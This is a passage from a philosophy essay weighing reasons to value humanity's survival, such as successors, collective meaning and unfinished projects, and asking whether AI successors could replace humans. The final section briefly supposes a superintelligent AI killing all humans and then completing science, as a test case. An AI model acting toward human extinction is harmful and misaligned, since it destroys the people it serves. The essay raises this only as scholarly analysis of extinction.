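| Our projects need successors (Scheffler) | Very little | Mostly |
| Humanity has value for its own sake (Frick) | Not obviously | Probably |
| Shared projects are unfinished (Knutzen) | Only if more people get further | Yes, if it could finish them |
| Humanity's history could be more meaningful (Masny) | Perhaps, until it is meaningful enough | Possibly |

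Masny's argument is the hardest case. If more great art and discoveries always made history more meaningful, a larger future would usually be better in this respect. But he notes that collective meaning could be like meaning in a single life as Wolf understands it, which we should want enough of without trying to maximise. He leaves open when, if ever, humanity's history would have enough meaning.

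A reason that doesn't grow with the number of people can still be strong. Scheffler says that he would without hesitation choose to die sooner and have humanity survive, rather than live longer as the only person on Earth. But this choice is an imperfect test of the reason's strength, because in the second case eight billion people also die at once and he is left alone. A fairer question is how many years of life he would give up to prevent humanity from dying out after everyone now alive had died naturally.

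In Boston Review, Johnston proposes a different comparison, in which everyone you love is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can free them, but then a device will end humanity once they have all died of natural causes. Many people would find this choice agonising, which suggests that they don't simply care more about unborn strangers. Johnston thinks that even this test is unfair, because the strangers are so numerous that a little impartial kindness towards each of them could decide the matter. Knutzen doesn't say how much weight collective meaning should have, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it.

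Suppose the meaning at stake in humanity's survival has a fixed weight, equal to the value of the lives of all eight billion people now alive. For someone who otherwise counted only existing people, that would double the benefit of preventing extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $100 spent on AI safety would then do as much good as saving 0.016 lives instead of 0.008, which is still less than the 0.025 lives it would save if spent on bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the doubling would raise the figure for AI safety from 0.4 lives to 0.8. Meaning could therefore considerably strengthen a good case for AI safety, but it wouldn't multiply the benefit by billions, as counting future lives does.

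For the same reason, it gives little support to long shots. The donor in Thornley's example raised the chance of survival by one in ten quadrillion. If survival had a fixed value of eight billion lives, that gift would be worth less than a millionth of one life.

These reasons do depend on what the future is like. Johnston says he would be just as demoralised to learn that humanity's future consisted of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or of people living contentedly as food for aliens, as to learn that humanity had no future. Someone who wants successors to carry on her work also wants them to have lives in which the work can still matter.

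### Whether AI could take our place

Someone who cares only about total welfare could accept a flourishing AI civilisation as a replacement for humanity, but reasons from meaning are harder to satisfy with a substitute.

Scheffler asks what we would feel if humans were about to disappear but a new species of non-human persons was about to emerge. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history related to ours. But he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival, partly because we wouldn't feel at home in its future as we do in a human one. He compares our usual relation to the future to having to leave a party early. If strangers of another kind had taken over the party, it would be harder to feel that we had ever belonged there.

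Frick thinks humanity itself has value, but the paper *‘Humanity’* points out that we can't tell whether humanity has gone extinct until we know what it is. If the word refers to our biological species, AI could no more preserve humanity than dogs could preserve wolves. If it refers to a tradition of language, art and moral argument, AI systems that continued the tradition might preserve some of what was valuable.

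*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts views about extinction into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for instance because it kills people. Further-loss views hold that the end of humanity is an additional loss, and pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity ended. Frick and Knutzen both identify further losses. But if superintelligent AI killed everyone and then completed science, the loss Frick identifies would probably remain, while the one Knutzen identifies might not.

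Knutzen describes future *human beings* continuing our projects, but his argument doesn't clearly exclude other successors. If what matters is that someone reaches a full understanding of nature, an AI could do it, even one that had killed all humans. Wolf's account suggests a further condition, because on her view a project adds meaning only if those who work on it care about it. An AI that worked out all the laws of physics without caring about them, or about anything else, would finish the work but give it no meaning.
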